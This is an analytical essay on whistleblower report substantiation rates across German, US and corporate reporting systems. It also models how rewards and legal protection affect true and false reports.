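Both probably happened more often than the single penalty suggests. According to Externe Meldestelle des Bundes, authorities responsible for workplace safety, the environment, fire safety and food hygiene made site visits after receiving its letters, and companies corrected the breaches that inspectors found. If an inspector makes a factory seal its drain, the technician's report has been confirmed, even if no one is fined.

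Reports forwarded to employers most often concerned a missing or badly run internal reporting channel, and employers rarely ignored the office. A company that sets up a channel after receiving a letter from the office has in effect admitted that the report was right. A substantiation rate based on penalties would exclude all of these cases.

### Limited powers, weak cases or too little time

Whistleblowing Monitor's summary attributes the small number of penalties to the office's legal design. Kölbel attributes it both to that design, including the office's limited role and powers, and to the reports, which mostly describe minor or moderately serious breaches. He rules out the office's own practice as a cause and warns that 18 months is a short period to judge.

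Much of the drop between reports received and reports forwarded comes from who sent the reports and what they alleged. About 20% came from people with no work connection to the organization. In the sample, the office had finished with 48 such reports and forwarded none to prosecutors or another authority. It had finished with 98 reports from current or former staff and forwarded 38 (39%). It also forwarded 30 of the 56 finished reports initially classified as possible crimes. A relevant allegation from an employee therefore had a much better chance of being forwarded than the overall rate of 15%.

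The share of reports forwarded also depends on how much time the office has had to process them. More than half of all reports were still open, or the office had not yet recorded why it closed them. Kölbel's tables appear to group reports by the half-year in which they arrived. If so, the office had forwarded 24% of those from late 2023, 17% from early 2024 and 11% from late 2024.

It's less clear that more time would produce many convictions. Prosecutors had finished 16 investigations from the earliest group without bringing charges. But cases without evidence tend to end sooner than cases that go to trial, so the 25 finished investigations may be weaker than the rest. The number is also small enough that, even if one in nine investigations led to charges, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among 25.

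The argument about limited powers is plausible but harder to test. To protect reporters, the office often removes identifying details from the accounts it sends to prosecutors. Many prosecutors are reluctant to start from such an account because they expect to question the reporter as a witness. The office might confirm more reports if it could investigate them itself while keeping reporters' identities secret.

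Two facts weaken this explanation. Kölbel cites earlier research on reporting systems run by German and Austrian police, who can investigate, and even there only a small share of reports led to investigations by prosecutors and a smaller share to penalties. The German office also makes little use of the powers it has, having made only five requests to employers. Kölbel responds that deeper inquiries are not the office's legal task and that calling an employer could expose the reporter. Still, the low number of requests reflects the staff's view of their role as well as the law.

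Ideally, the effect of limited powers would be measured by comparing two offices that receive similar reports, only one of which can investigate. Without that comparison, the effect remains uncertain, and the data most clearly support the mix of reports and the short follow-up as explanations. The study provides very little evidence on whether the reports were accurate.

### Figures from other countries

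The latest totals from other national authorities mostly measure how many people report.

| Country and authority | Latest total | What it counts | Outcome given with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, federal reporting office | 1,802 in 2024 | Reports from anyone, though obvious mistakes count as requests for advice since October 2024 | 71 sent to prosecutors, 143 to other authorities; no court cases known |
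| Denmark, National Whistleblower Scheme | 282 in 2025 | External reports received | None |
| Ireland, Revenue (the tax authority) | 241 in 2025 | Reports from its own staff and from workers elsewhere | None |
| Estonia, all authorities | 0 from September 2024 to July 2025 | Cases under the new law | Not applicable |

Reports to Denmark's National Whistleblower Scheme rose by almost 25% in 2024, to 186, according to GRIP's *Whistleblower reports in Denmark increased during 2024*. They rose by another 51% in 2025, according to GRIP's *Denmark's National Whistleblower Scheme sees record number of reports during 2025*. EESC notes that the Danish authority attributes the 2024 growth to greater public awareness. If so, that growth is weak evidence of how much wrongdoing there was or how accurate the reports were.

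Ireland's figure, from the Irish Examiner's *Protected disclosures made to Revenue up 40% in 2025* (2026), combines internal and external reports, which the directive separates. A tax official who reports a colleague to Revenue is reporting internally, while a shop assistant who tells Revenue that her employer hides its sales is reporting externally. The two may differ a great deal in how much they know and how easily Revenue can check their claims.

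The Courts Service's *Protected Disclosure Annual Report 2025* states that Irish law requires every public body to send the responsible minister yearly figures on the disclosures it receives. These figures make it possible to compile national totals. The Courts Service received no disclosures that year. According to Revenue, public bodies must also publish the action they took, but "action taken" can describe anything from a referral to a prosecution.

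The Estonian government reported no cases, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *No Whistleblower Cases Highlighted in EU Report*. That figure is difficult to interpret because every public authority and municipality in Estonia may receive reports, and the government would know of a case only if one of them passed the information on.

Some Danish government bodies publish more about their own internal schemes. In 2025, the foreign ministry (Udenrigsministeriet) received 21 reports. It rejected 16 because they fell outside the law or were unrelated to the ministry, shelved three for lack of information, and considered two on their merits. The armed forces (Forsvaret) considered 20 of 44 reports on their merits, rejected 22 and redirected two. The ministry considered 10% of its reports and the armed forces 45%, mostly because of how many fell outside each scheme's remit. These percentages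 are not substantiation rates, because considering a report is only the first step in checking it.

### How two countries could get different rates from the same reports

National definitions would affect the rates even if every authority published full outcomes. French law covers threats to the public interest even if they break no rule, while Germany's federal office must close reports about lawful conduct. If a nurse reported that her care home had dangerously few night staff but met the legal minimum, her report would be valid in France but not in Germany.

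Suppose French and German authorities each receive the same 100 reports, 30 of which describe lawful but harmful conduct. Investigators could confirm the facts in 15 of those 30 and in 21 of the other 70. France could report a substantiation rate of 36%. Germany would confirm only the 21, for a rate of 21%, or 30% if it excluded the 30 reports that its law does not cover.

Counting rules can have an even larger effect. Germany forwarded 342 of the 2,212 reports it received, or 15%. Suppose another country received and forwarded the same reports, but counted only those its office had finished with and left out any it had closed because the law didn't cover the reporter. By Kölbel's figures, about 760 reports would remain, and the country's forwarding rate would be 45%.

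## Bodies that make a finding on each case they accept

Germany's federal office seldom learns whether the reports it forwards are true. Some other bodies reach a finding, substantiated or not, on nearly every report they agree to examine. Their rates come closest to showing how often whistleblowers are right, because they don't depend on whether anyone was fined, settled or claimed a reward. But these rates cover only reports that passed screening. The US Office of Special Counsel (OSC) now refers about 1% of federal employees' disclosures for investigation, and the agencies that investigate them substantiate about two-thirds.

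### A federal employee's disclosure

A medical officer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told OSC that his office had too few doctors. He said the shortage had created a huge backlog of reviews for the medical clearance that pilots and air traffic controllers need to work. He also alleged that the delays discouraged pilots from disclosing illnesses and medications.

OSC's intake staff close filings that are duplicates or outside its jurisdiction, and its lawyers then apply the "substantial likelihood" test to the rest. A disclosure must concern a breach of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, censorship of research, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

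The department head who receives a referral may pass it to the accused agency. In another FAA case, OSC referred a disclosure to the Secretary of Transportation on January 4, 2024. The department delegated it to the FAA on January 23, and the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation completed its *Report of Investigation* (2024) on December 3. The process took 11 months, although the standard limit is 60 days. OSC sends finished reports to the President and Congress with any comments from the whistleblower.

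The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Whistleblower Disclosure Highlights FAA Medical Certification Backlogs and Airspace Safety Concerns* (2026) reports the outcome of the medical officer's case. The FAA acknowledged the delays but did not attribute them to understaffing, and it found no danger to public safety. It nevertheless hired 26 more medical officers. The whistleblower pointed out that the FAA had not disputed that hundreds of pilots kept flying while possibly medically unfit.

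AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes* reports that this hiring increased the number of medical officers from 52 to 78, and that OSC disagreed with the FAA's conclusion that the safety allegations were unsubstantiated. A count based on the agency's conclusion would list this disclosure as unsubstantiated, even though the backlog was real and the FAA hired more doctors after investigating it.

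### Three rates from OSC's figures

OSC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives four years of results. It counts a disclosure as substantiated if the agency confirmed any part of it.

| Fiscal year | Received | Referred | Agency reports sent on | Substantiated | Unsubstantiated | Substantiated, as a share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 74 | 45 | 29 | 61% |
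| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 70 | 44 | 26 | 63% |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 43 | 34 | 8 | 81% |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 49 | 30 | 17 | 64% |
| Total | 6,457 | 97 | 236 | 153 | 80 | 66% |

In fiscal 2025, agencies substantiated 64% of the disclosures on which they made a finding. The 30 substantiated disclosures equaled 1.2% of those OSC received that year and 130% of those it referred. The last figure exceeds 100% because agencies take so long to investigate that most of the reports OSC sent on in 2025 concerned disclosures from earlier years.

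A better estimate is that about 0.6% of the disclosures filed in 2025 will be substantiated. OSC referred 0.9% of new disclosures to agencies, and agencies have recently substantiated 66% of the referrals they decided. The estimate assumes that the 66% rate continues.

The 66% partly measures how well OSC's lawyers choose which disclosures to refer. It is little evidence of how many of the roughly 2,500 disclosures they did not refer in 2025 were true. If 5% of those were true, the true ones would outnumber the year's substantiated disclosures by about four to one.

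Screening has also become much tighter. The number of disclosures nearly tripled between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, but OSC never referred more than 28 in a year. The additional disclosures may have been weaker, or OSC may not have had enough staff to develop more cases.

Tighter screening doesn't necessarily produce a higher substantiation rate. HeraldNet's *Federal watchdog urges stronger air-safety oversight* reports that OSC received 178 disclosures from FAA employees between 2007 and 2012. It referred 44 of them (25%) to the Transportation Department, and 39 of those (89%) were substantiated. OSC referred a much larger share of FAA disclosures then than it does of all disclosures now, and more of the referred ones were substantiated. The FAA may have been unusual, since it had one of the highest rates of whistleblowing per employee in the government. Still, the comparison is a reason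 to doubt that OSC's lawyers now set aside only weak disclosures.

### Allegations about nuclear safety

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors and other users of radioactive material, requires much less than OSC does to accept a case. It defines an allegation as an assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity it regulates, "the validity of which has not been established". The person making the allegation doesn't have to show that it is probably true.

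The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. Most contained one to three concerns. Over the five years to 2024, the NRC substantiated roughly 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material, such as fuel plants and hospitals.

| Subject | Five-year average | 2023 | 2024 |
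|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 22% | 26% | 18% |
| Other users of radioactive material | 47% | 56% | 39% |

The 2024 figure for other users may change because some concerns were still open.

These rates differ from a true whistleblower rate in two ways, which have opposite effects. The most common concerns are about discrimination, the NRC's term for retaliation against workers who raise safety issues. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns from 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Removing discrimination concerns would probably raise the reactor rate. But companies themselves reported 48% of the concerns about deliberate or reckless violations. A company that reports its own employee has often looked into the matter already, so removing those concerns would probably lower the rate.

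The gap between reactors and other users may also depend more on what is reported than on who reports it. In recent years, many concerns have come from consumers who noticed radioactive products, such as gunsights, for sale online. The NRC can check whether a seller has a license much more easily than whether a manager has intimidated workers.

Here too, the substantiation rate depends on the unit counted. In its tables for individual sites, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an allegation as substantiated if it confirms at least one of the concerns in it. If each concern had a 22% chance of being confirmed, regardless of the others, an allegation with two concerns would have a 39% chance of counting as substantiated, and one with three would have a 53% chance.

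A stricter count gives a much lower rate. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists only substantiated allegations that led to formal NRC action, such as a violation or an order. There were 32 at operating reactors between January 2020 and November 2024. Over almost the same period, the NRC received about 700 allegations from people at those sites, so fewer than one in 20 led to action. An allegation can be at least partly right without leading to formal action. At the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC substantiated 20 allegations from 2021 and 2022 alone, but only three in the whole period led to action.

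### One confirmed allegation and one unconfirmed

In 2024, the NRC received 20 allegations from people at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, up from four the year before. Ten of the concerns were about a "chilling effect", meaning workers felt discouraged from raising safety issues.

NRC inspectors interviewed 12 people from the engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection departments, and concluded that they felt free to speak up. A specialist in safety culture then led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors. The team found that senior managers' behavior had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command, and the NRC substantiated the allegation about operations. If the NRC had stopped after the first 12 interviews, it might have concluded that the allegation was wrong.

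The plant's workers were right about the atmosphere in one department, but the NRC did not substantiate any of their six concerns about retaliatory discrimination. A third of the people who raised those concerns chose not to pursue them.

In the third quarter of 2024, someone anonymously alleged a chilled work environment at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois. The NRC found the allegation too vague to evaluate. Late that year, its inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 people as part of a broader inspection and concluded that workers were comfortable raising concerns.

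That inspection is real evidence against the allegation, and most unsubstantiated reports have no such evidence against them. It doesn't rule out a problem in one small team, since the anonymous person never said where the problem was. But the allegation would probably have gone unsubstantiated even without the inspection, because the NRC had nothing specific to check.

### Disclosures about aviation safety

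The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation handles safety disclosures from FAA staff and from employees of companies the FAA regulates. The FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023) traces the 154 disclosures the office received in fiscal 2022.

| Result | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| Needed no further investigation | 49 |
| Sent to the FAA's safety hotline | 35 |
| Referred for investigation | 70 |
| – violation found | 15 |
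| – no violation found | 22 |
| – handled through a company's voluntary disclosure program | 1 |
| – investigation or review unfinished | 32 |

The 15 violations are 10% of all disclosures, 21% of those investigated, and 41% of those on which the FAA had decided whether there was a violation. If the FAA also found violations in 41% of the unfinished cases, the share of all disclosures with a violation would rise from 10% to 18%.

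The 49 disclosures that needed no further investigation included duplicates and matters the FAA had already looked into, so some of them could have been accurate. Duplicates can also inflate the number of violations. Four of the 15 violations stem from disclosures by FAA employees who appear to have made the same allegation, that officials had overlooked serious safety problems at a passenger airline. If those four count as one, the FAA found violations in 12 of 34 decided matters, or 35%.

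A finding of "no violation" means that the FAA found no breach of a regulation, order or standard. One pilot reported excessive working days and flight times of more than ten hours. The FAA found a violation, and corrective action followed. A program manager at another company reported that the company had ignored his guidance on training requirements, and the FAA found no violation. The company may well have ignored him, but that would not be a violation if its training still met the rules.

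In the Seattle Times article *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*, Malone analyzed the FAA's reports for 2020 to 2023 and reports that violations were found in 8.5% of 728 safety complaints, or about 62. The FAA dismissed nearly four in ten before gathering any facts. Malone writes that more than 90% of complaints "ended with no violation found", but this phrase covers more than the cases in which the FAA specifically found no violation. In fiscal 2022, the FAA made that finding in only 22 of 154 disclosures, or 14%, and most of the others were dismissed, redirected or unfinished.

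An FAA spokesman told Malone that the agency also discards complaints if it doesn't believe that reporting put the person's job at risk. A mechanic who accurately reports a cracked part and suffers no consequences might therefore not qualify as a whistleblower.

### Company hotlines

Most reports in this area go to employers, not regulators. NAVEX, which sells hotline and compliance software, publishes the largest set of figures. Its latest set covers 2.37 million reports from more than 4,000 organizations in 2025. The typical organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net (2026).

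Employers substantiated fewer than half of the reports, according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing and Compliance in Europe* (2026). The rate had fallen somewhat but was still high by long-term standards, and it varied greatly by subject. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) gives rates above 50% for nine of 24 types of report. Employers substantiated 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, and 56% of those about global trade. The rate for imminent threats is probably high partly because some of them, such as a blocked fire exit, are easy to verify.

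These rates are not directly comparable with the regulators'. NAVEX's customers investigate their own staff and decide what counts as substantiated. They may also be more willing to confirm some reports than others. A retailer could face lawsuits if it confirms that its finance director falsified the accounts, while confirming that a cashier stole from the till carries little such risk. NAVEX has an interest in showing that hotlines produce useful information, though it does not decide the cases itself.

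NAVEX found that rates were broadly similar across regions in 2025. More detailed figures are available from the previous edition, by NAVEX (2025).

| Region | Private companies | Public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 50% | 45% |
| Asia-Pacific | 50% | 47% |
| North America | 49% | 42% |
| South America | 67% | 43% |

The rates all fall between 42% and 50%, except for private companies in South America. European companies take nearly twice as long as the global average to close a case, but their rate doesn't seem very different.

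### Anonymous and named reports

Europe also has the highest share of anonymous reports in NAVEX's data, yet its substantiation rate was slightly higher than North America's in the 2025 edition. If anonymous reports were much less likely to be substantiated, Europe's rate should have been lower, all else being equal.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Suppose employers in both regions substantiate 50% of named reports and 35% of anonymous ones, and that 70% of reports are anonymous in Europe and 50% in North America. The overall rate would be 39.5% in Europe and 42.5% in North America. Small differences in what the reports are about could easily hide that gap of three percentage points, so anonymous reports could be substantiated much less often than named ones within each region without a noticeable difference between the regional rates.

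The Quad Cities allegation shows why anonymous reports might be substantiated less often. If the reporter had given a name, an inspector could have phoned to ask which department the allegation concerned. A lower rate for anonymous reports could therefore reflect missing information at least as much as false claims.

In NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, the accounting researcher Kyle Welch writes that second-hand reports turned out to be more credible than people had thought. This may matter for programs such as OSC's, which set aside unsupported second-hand accounts.

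### What a busy hotline predicts

Welch's conclusion comes from research with Stephen Stubben, a professor at the University of Utah. NAVEX gave them limited access to anonymized hotline records from 2004 to 2017, covering about 5,000 public companies. They obtained data on government fines from Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks corporate penalties, and examined whether companies with more hotline use later had more legal trouble.

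Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The association was stronger over three years.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that more reports do not necessarily mean more problems. They attribute higher numbers of reports to managers' efforts to deal with problems before they become lawsuits. If a warehouse worker reports harassment and the company stops it, the worker has less reason to sue.

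The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, because the companies with busier hotlines were also older and more profitable, and a well-run company might both encourage reports and break fewer laws. But the results are evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of widespread misconduct or unreliable employees. The researchers also point out in NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* that a company can reduce its reports to zero by not telling anyone about the hotline, and they cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

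For the same reason, a high substantiation rate isn't always a good sign. If employees report only what they can prove, the company will confirm most of their reports but miss early warnings.

### When the accused organization investigates itself

Published substantiation rates are not generally lower for organizations that investigate themselves than for outside investigators, even though an organization has an obvious reason to clear itself.

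| Reports | Who makes the finding | Substantiated, as a share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| OSC referrals, fiscal 2022 to 2025 | The accused agency | 66% |
| Company hotlines, 2025 | The employer | Under 50% |
| Nuclear concerns not about reactors, 2020 to 2024 | The NRC | 47% |
| FAA safety disclosures, fiscal 2022 | The FAA, mostly judging companies | 41% |
| Nuclear concerns about reactors, 2020 to 2024 | The NRC | 22% |

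Federal agencies judging themselves have the highest rate, but they also receive the most heavily screened cases, so comparing the rates alone can't separate bias from differences in caseload. If 90% of the disclosures that OSC refers are true, and agencies wrongly clear themselves in a quarter of the true cases, they would substantiate about 68% of referrals. Completely honest agencies would substantiate the same share if 68% of the referred disclosures were true.

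The same FAA office handles complaints about the FAA and about private companies, so its findings on the two can be compared. Of the disclosures it received up to early March 2022, it had decided 24 about companies and found violations in 9. It had also decided four about the FAA itself and found violations in all of them. These results show no sign of leniency toward the FAA, but the four disclosures appear to concern the same airline, and their file numbers suggest that they came through OSC, which would already have judged them likely to be right.

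Agencies sometimes confirm embarrassing allegations. Employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration disclosed that the agency had labeled active mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned", which let it avoid legally required inspections. An investigation substantiated this and found that the agency had given Congress misleading information about its inspection rates.

The best evidence of bias comes from outside reviews of agencies' findings. In *OSC's 2024 Accomplishments Include Record Breaking Results and First Ever Actions*, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (OSC) describes two findings that the Special Counsel considered unreasonable. One concerned the FAA's handling of a potentially dangerous landing approach at Detroit's airport. In the other, U.S. Customs and Border Protection maintained that a duty officer alone had decided not to let an air unit respond to emergency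 calls, despite evidence that senior officials were involved. If both were among the eight disclosures that agencies found unsubstantiated in fiscal 2024, the Special Counsel considered a quarter of those findings unreasonable. However, OSC chose which cases to highlight, and its lawyers review the agency's report without investigating the case themselves.

Companies' findings rarely get even that much outside review. Malone reports that Boeing managers sometimes investigated complaints against themselves under the company's internal program, Speak Up. Sam Mohawk, a quality inspector, alleged that the 737 MAX factory was losing track of substandard parts, which he feared had ended up in planes. According to his lawyer, Boeing passed his report to the managers he was complaining about. Boeing investigated twice and found no evidence that anyone had installed defective parts. It concluded that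 none of his concerns affected safety, though it called his disclosure useful.

A Boeing spokeswoman told Malone that the company had not found any public whistleblower's claim about airplane safety to be valid, although some of their claims had led to improvements in its factories. Mohawk also took his allegations to the FAA. If the FAA reaches its own finding, readers will be able to compare it with Boeing's finding on the same claims, which they can't do with the published rates.

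## Why reports fail, and whether rewards produce false ones

Most reports to whistleblower programs are never substantiated. Critics of rewards suspect that many of these reports come from people who are guessing or lying in the hope of money. The published figures don't show whether this is true, because most failed reports fail before anyone checks their accuracy. In theory, rewards and legal protection should each increase both true and false reports. A study of more than 5,000 lawsuits found that higher rewards led to more suits and a somewhat larger share of settlements, but its data did not show which suits were false.

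### What failed reports consist of

An ideal study would sort a sample of failed reports into those that were knowingly false, mistaken, outside the program's authority, and true but unproved. But programs' figures mostly show how many reports nobody investigated. The table covers finished cases that led to no violation or tax adjustment.

| Failed reports | What counts as investigated but not confirmed | Number |
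|---|---|---|
| 12,477 IRS claims closed in fiscal 2024 | An examination led to no relevant change in the tax | 128 (1%) |
| 107 FAA disclosures from fiscal 2022 | An investigation found no breach of a rule | 22 (21%) |
| 718 reports that Germany's federal office closed for a specific reason | No such category, since the office judges only whether the law covers a report and whether it offers enough leads | None recorded |

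Reports that investigators did not confirm could still be accurate, and none of these categories separates a lie from an honest mistake. To show that someone lied, an investigator has to prove that the report was untrue and that the reporter knew it. An agency that has already set a report aside has little reason to try. Prosecutors did look into this in the case of the Liechtenstein doctor, and they closed the inquiry.

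Kwok (2011) points out in *The Price of Private Enforcement Under the False Claims Act* that earlier studies did not clearly identify people who make false accusations, although their results suggested that most whistleblowers do not. Staff at Germany's federal office rarely saw obviously false accusations, but they may have missed more convincing ones.

Court records offer one possible measure of how many suits are dishonest. According to Bigus and Momsen, a relator who brings a false claim in bad faith may have to pay the defendant's costs if the government did not join the suit. The number of court orders to pay these costs would be a minimum, since some defendants will not think it worthwhile to ask for one.

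A low substantiation rate does not by itself show that rewards produce false reports. Bigus and Momsen cite a study by Kuang, Lee and Qin of 770 external reports about financial misconduct at listed US companies between 2004 and 2014, of which 237, or 31%, were substantiated. Bigus and Momsen find this unsurprising, because US law offers rewards and requires only that whistleblowers have a reasonable belief. But the other 533 reports could have failed for reasons other than being false, and Congress did not create the SEC's current reward program until 2010, more than halfway through the period.

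### How sure a person has to be

Rewards could still increase the number of false reports, even if nobody can count them. A simple model of one person's decision shows how.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist suspects that her employer is billing the government for drugs it never dispensed. Let *p* be the probability that she is right, given what she has seen. Assume for now that the authorities never confirm an untrue report. Her decision then depends on five other quantities:

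- *b*, the value she places on exposing real wrongdoing;
- *r*, the reward;
- *s*, the probability that the authorities confirm a true report and pay for it;
- *c*, the cost of reporting whether or not she is right, such as lost pay;
- *f*, the further cost if she is wrong, such as guilt or a lawsuit.

On average, she gains from reporting if

*p*(*b* + *sr*) − (1 − *p*)*f* − *c* > 0,

which is the same as

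*p* > (*c* + *f*) / (*b* + *sr* + *f*).

The right-hand side is her threshold, or how sure she has to be before she reports. Suppose *b* is $100,000, *c* is $60,000 and *f* is $25,000. Without a reward, her threshold is 85/125, or 68%. If she has a 30% chance of receiving $150,000 for a true report, the threshold falls to 85/170, or 50%. Legal protection that reduced *c* to $37,500 would also lower the threshold to 50% without a reward.

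Suppose 1,000 employees stand to gain and lose as much as the pharmacist but have different amounts of evidence. They judge their evidence well, so 70% of those who are 70% sure are right.

| How sure they are | Employees | Right | Wrong | Report without a reward? | Report with a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 55% | 300 | 165 | 135 | No | Yes |
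| 30% | 400 | 120 | 280 | No | No |

Without the reward, 300 employees report and 230 of them (77%) are right. With it, 600 report and 395 (66%) are right. The reward therefore produces 165 more true reports and 135 more false ones, all made in good faith. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the additional frauds reported would have done and how much it costs to investigate an innocent employer.

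Rewards don't necessarily lower the share of reports that are true, because people also differ in what they stand to lose. A finance director might be 95% sure of a fraud but expect to lose $200,000 by reporting it. Without a reward, her threshold would be above 100%, so she would never report. A reward of $1 million would lower it to 53%, so she would report, and she would very likely be right. But the same reward would lower the pharmacist's threshold to 20%. The effect on the share of true reports therefore depends on how many people resemble each of them. This model also leaves out the incentive to collect more evidence before filing when authorities pay only for confirmed reports.

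Making reports easier to write would lower *c*. An AI system that drafts a detailed complaint in minutes saves effort but does not prevent retaliation, so it should make the most difference to people who have little to fear from retaliation, such as data miners. If the model is right, such tools would bring in more reports based on thin evidence, though they could also help an insider with good evidence explain it clearly.

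### When a lie could pay

In the model above, someone who knows that her report is untrue has a *p* of zero, so she would never file it. She could profit only if the authorities sometimes confirm untrue reports. If they do so with probability *q*, and she gets no satisfaction from lying, she gains on average when *q* is greater than (*c* + *f*) / (*r* + *f*). With the pharmacist's costs, *q* would have to exceed 49% for a reward of $150,000, but only 8% for a reward of $1 million. Large rewards are therefore much riskier in a program with low specificity.

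Legal protection creates a different temptation to report falsely, because it requires only a reasonable belief, not a confirmed report. Bigus and Momsen cite Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) for the concern that employees who do poor work may make unfounded reports to keep their jobs. For example, a salesman who expects to be fired could report an invented fraud and then call the firing retaliation. The employer might struggle to prove that he had lied, and some managers might keep him on to avoid a dispute. Bigus and Momsen knew of no study testing whether layoffs fall after a government introduces whistleblower protection.

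In 2016, Givati modeled how large a reward should be when insiders can fabricate evidence. In his model, as false reports become more likely, a company gains less from obeying the law because it may face a penalty anyway. The government can restore the incentive to obey by raising the reward and the penalty, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, false reports do so much harm that the best reward is zero. The best reward is also zero if reporting harms insiders too much relative to the damage from the misconduct, because a reward large enough to persuade them would attract too many false reports.

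In Givati's model, the case for rewards is stronger when false reports are unlikely. Relying on whistleblowers then works better than policing, according to Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) in *A fresh look at whistleblower rewards*. Both supporters and critics of rewards can therefore cite the model, and which side it supports depends on how common false reports are.

### Rewards in the laboratory

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested whether money makes employees more willing to report. They recruited 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Of these, 309 formed three-person firms, each with a manager and two employees, and the other 162 played members of the public. Members of each firm first worked on shared tasks meant to build loyalty.

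The manager could then "break the law", which earned money for the firm, including its employees, at the public's expense. Before learning what the manager had done, each employee decided whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, the employee received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50.

The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that lawbreaking cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The last two columns show the share of employees who were willing to report.

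| Public knew about its losses | Public could send faces | Without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards at least tripled willingness to report in three of the four settings and made no real difference in the fourth. Each percentage is based on only about 26 employees, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain, but the three increases are unlikely to be due to chance.

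The experiment supports the model's assumption that money persuades more people to speak up, but it can't show whether rewards produce false reports. Employees had no way to accuse an innocent manager, and they didn't have to interpret ambiguous evidence, so *p* was effectively 100% for everyone.

Money doesn't always encourage people to report. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Some were offered money for reporting an absence, and some were given examples of the penalties their colleagues might face. Fiorin concluded that people may dislike being paid to harm others so much that a reward discourages reporting. Bigus and Momsen cite an experiment in which rewards and protection made American accountants more willing to report fraud within their company and German accountants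 less willing. If a reward deters the most scrupulous people, the average report could become less accurate even if the number of reports does not grow.

### Higher rewards in the courts

Kwok studied a 2004 change in US tax law that in effect raised the percentage relators received under the False Claims Act, and found that they responded by bringing more cases worth less than $440,000. This fits the threshold model, since the earlier percentage of a very large fraud may already have been enough to persuade someone to report it. The additional cases could have been real frauds that people had previously thought not worth reporting, or weaker claims.

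Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used Engstrom's list of suits to examine 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. Three federal appeals courts had made rulings that increased what relators in their regions could expect to earn:

- In 1994, the Ninth Circuit issued the ruling on private settlements that Engstrom also studied.
- In 2002, the Eighth Circuit decided that damages could exceed the amount in the relator's original complaint.
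- In a case from 2007, the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

The researchers compared trial courts in these regions, before and after each ruling, with trial courts elsewhere. They would have expected the department to spend less time on the average suit and to join a smaller share of suits if higher rewards had mainly attracted baseless ones.

In regions where courts paid relators better, the number of suits rose by 6.9%, and the department's investigations became 36.5% longer. The share of suits the department joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 percentage points. The number of suits did not fall in other regions, so relators do not seem to have simply moved their cases to the courts that paid better.

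This is good evidence against the claim that higher rewards mainly bring in worthless suits, but it doesn't show that the number of false suits stayed the same. The table applies the results to 100 suits, starting from the study's average settlement rate of 18.5%.

| | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 100 | 106.9 |
| Share settled | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| Settled | 18.5 | 23.0 |
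| Not settled | 81.5 | 83.9 |

Both groups grew, but settled suits grew more. If all the improvement had come from the 6.9 additional suits, about 65% of them would have had to settle, more than three times the average rate. More likely, suits that relators would have filed anyway also began to settle more often.

The rulings could have caused this without making the allegations more accurate. A company that faces larger penalties has more reason to settle. The 1994 ruling also made private settlements easier and, Engstrom found, led the department to join more suits for reasons other than merit.

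To check whether the department had simply become more active, Dey and colleagues looked at False Claims Act cases that it had started itself. They found that the rulings affected those cases much less than they affected relators' suits, and took this as a sign that the results reflected a change in relators' behavior. But the department doesn't have to worry about private settlements in its own cases, so this comparison can't rule out that it joined more relators' suits to prevent bad deals. The study also relies on only three rulings, so other changes in those regions could have affected the results.

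### The case against rewards

Critics of rewards argue that disgruntled employees file baseless allegations that waste the time of regulators and companies. They also argue that employees who hope for a reward go straight to the authorities, even though managers are often better placed to judge a complaint and fix the problem. Nyreröd and Spagnolo note that a 2011 US government report on antitrust enforcement raised similar concerns.

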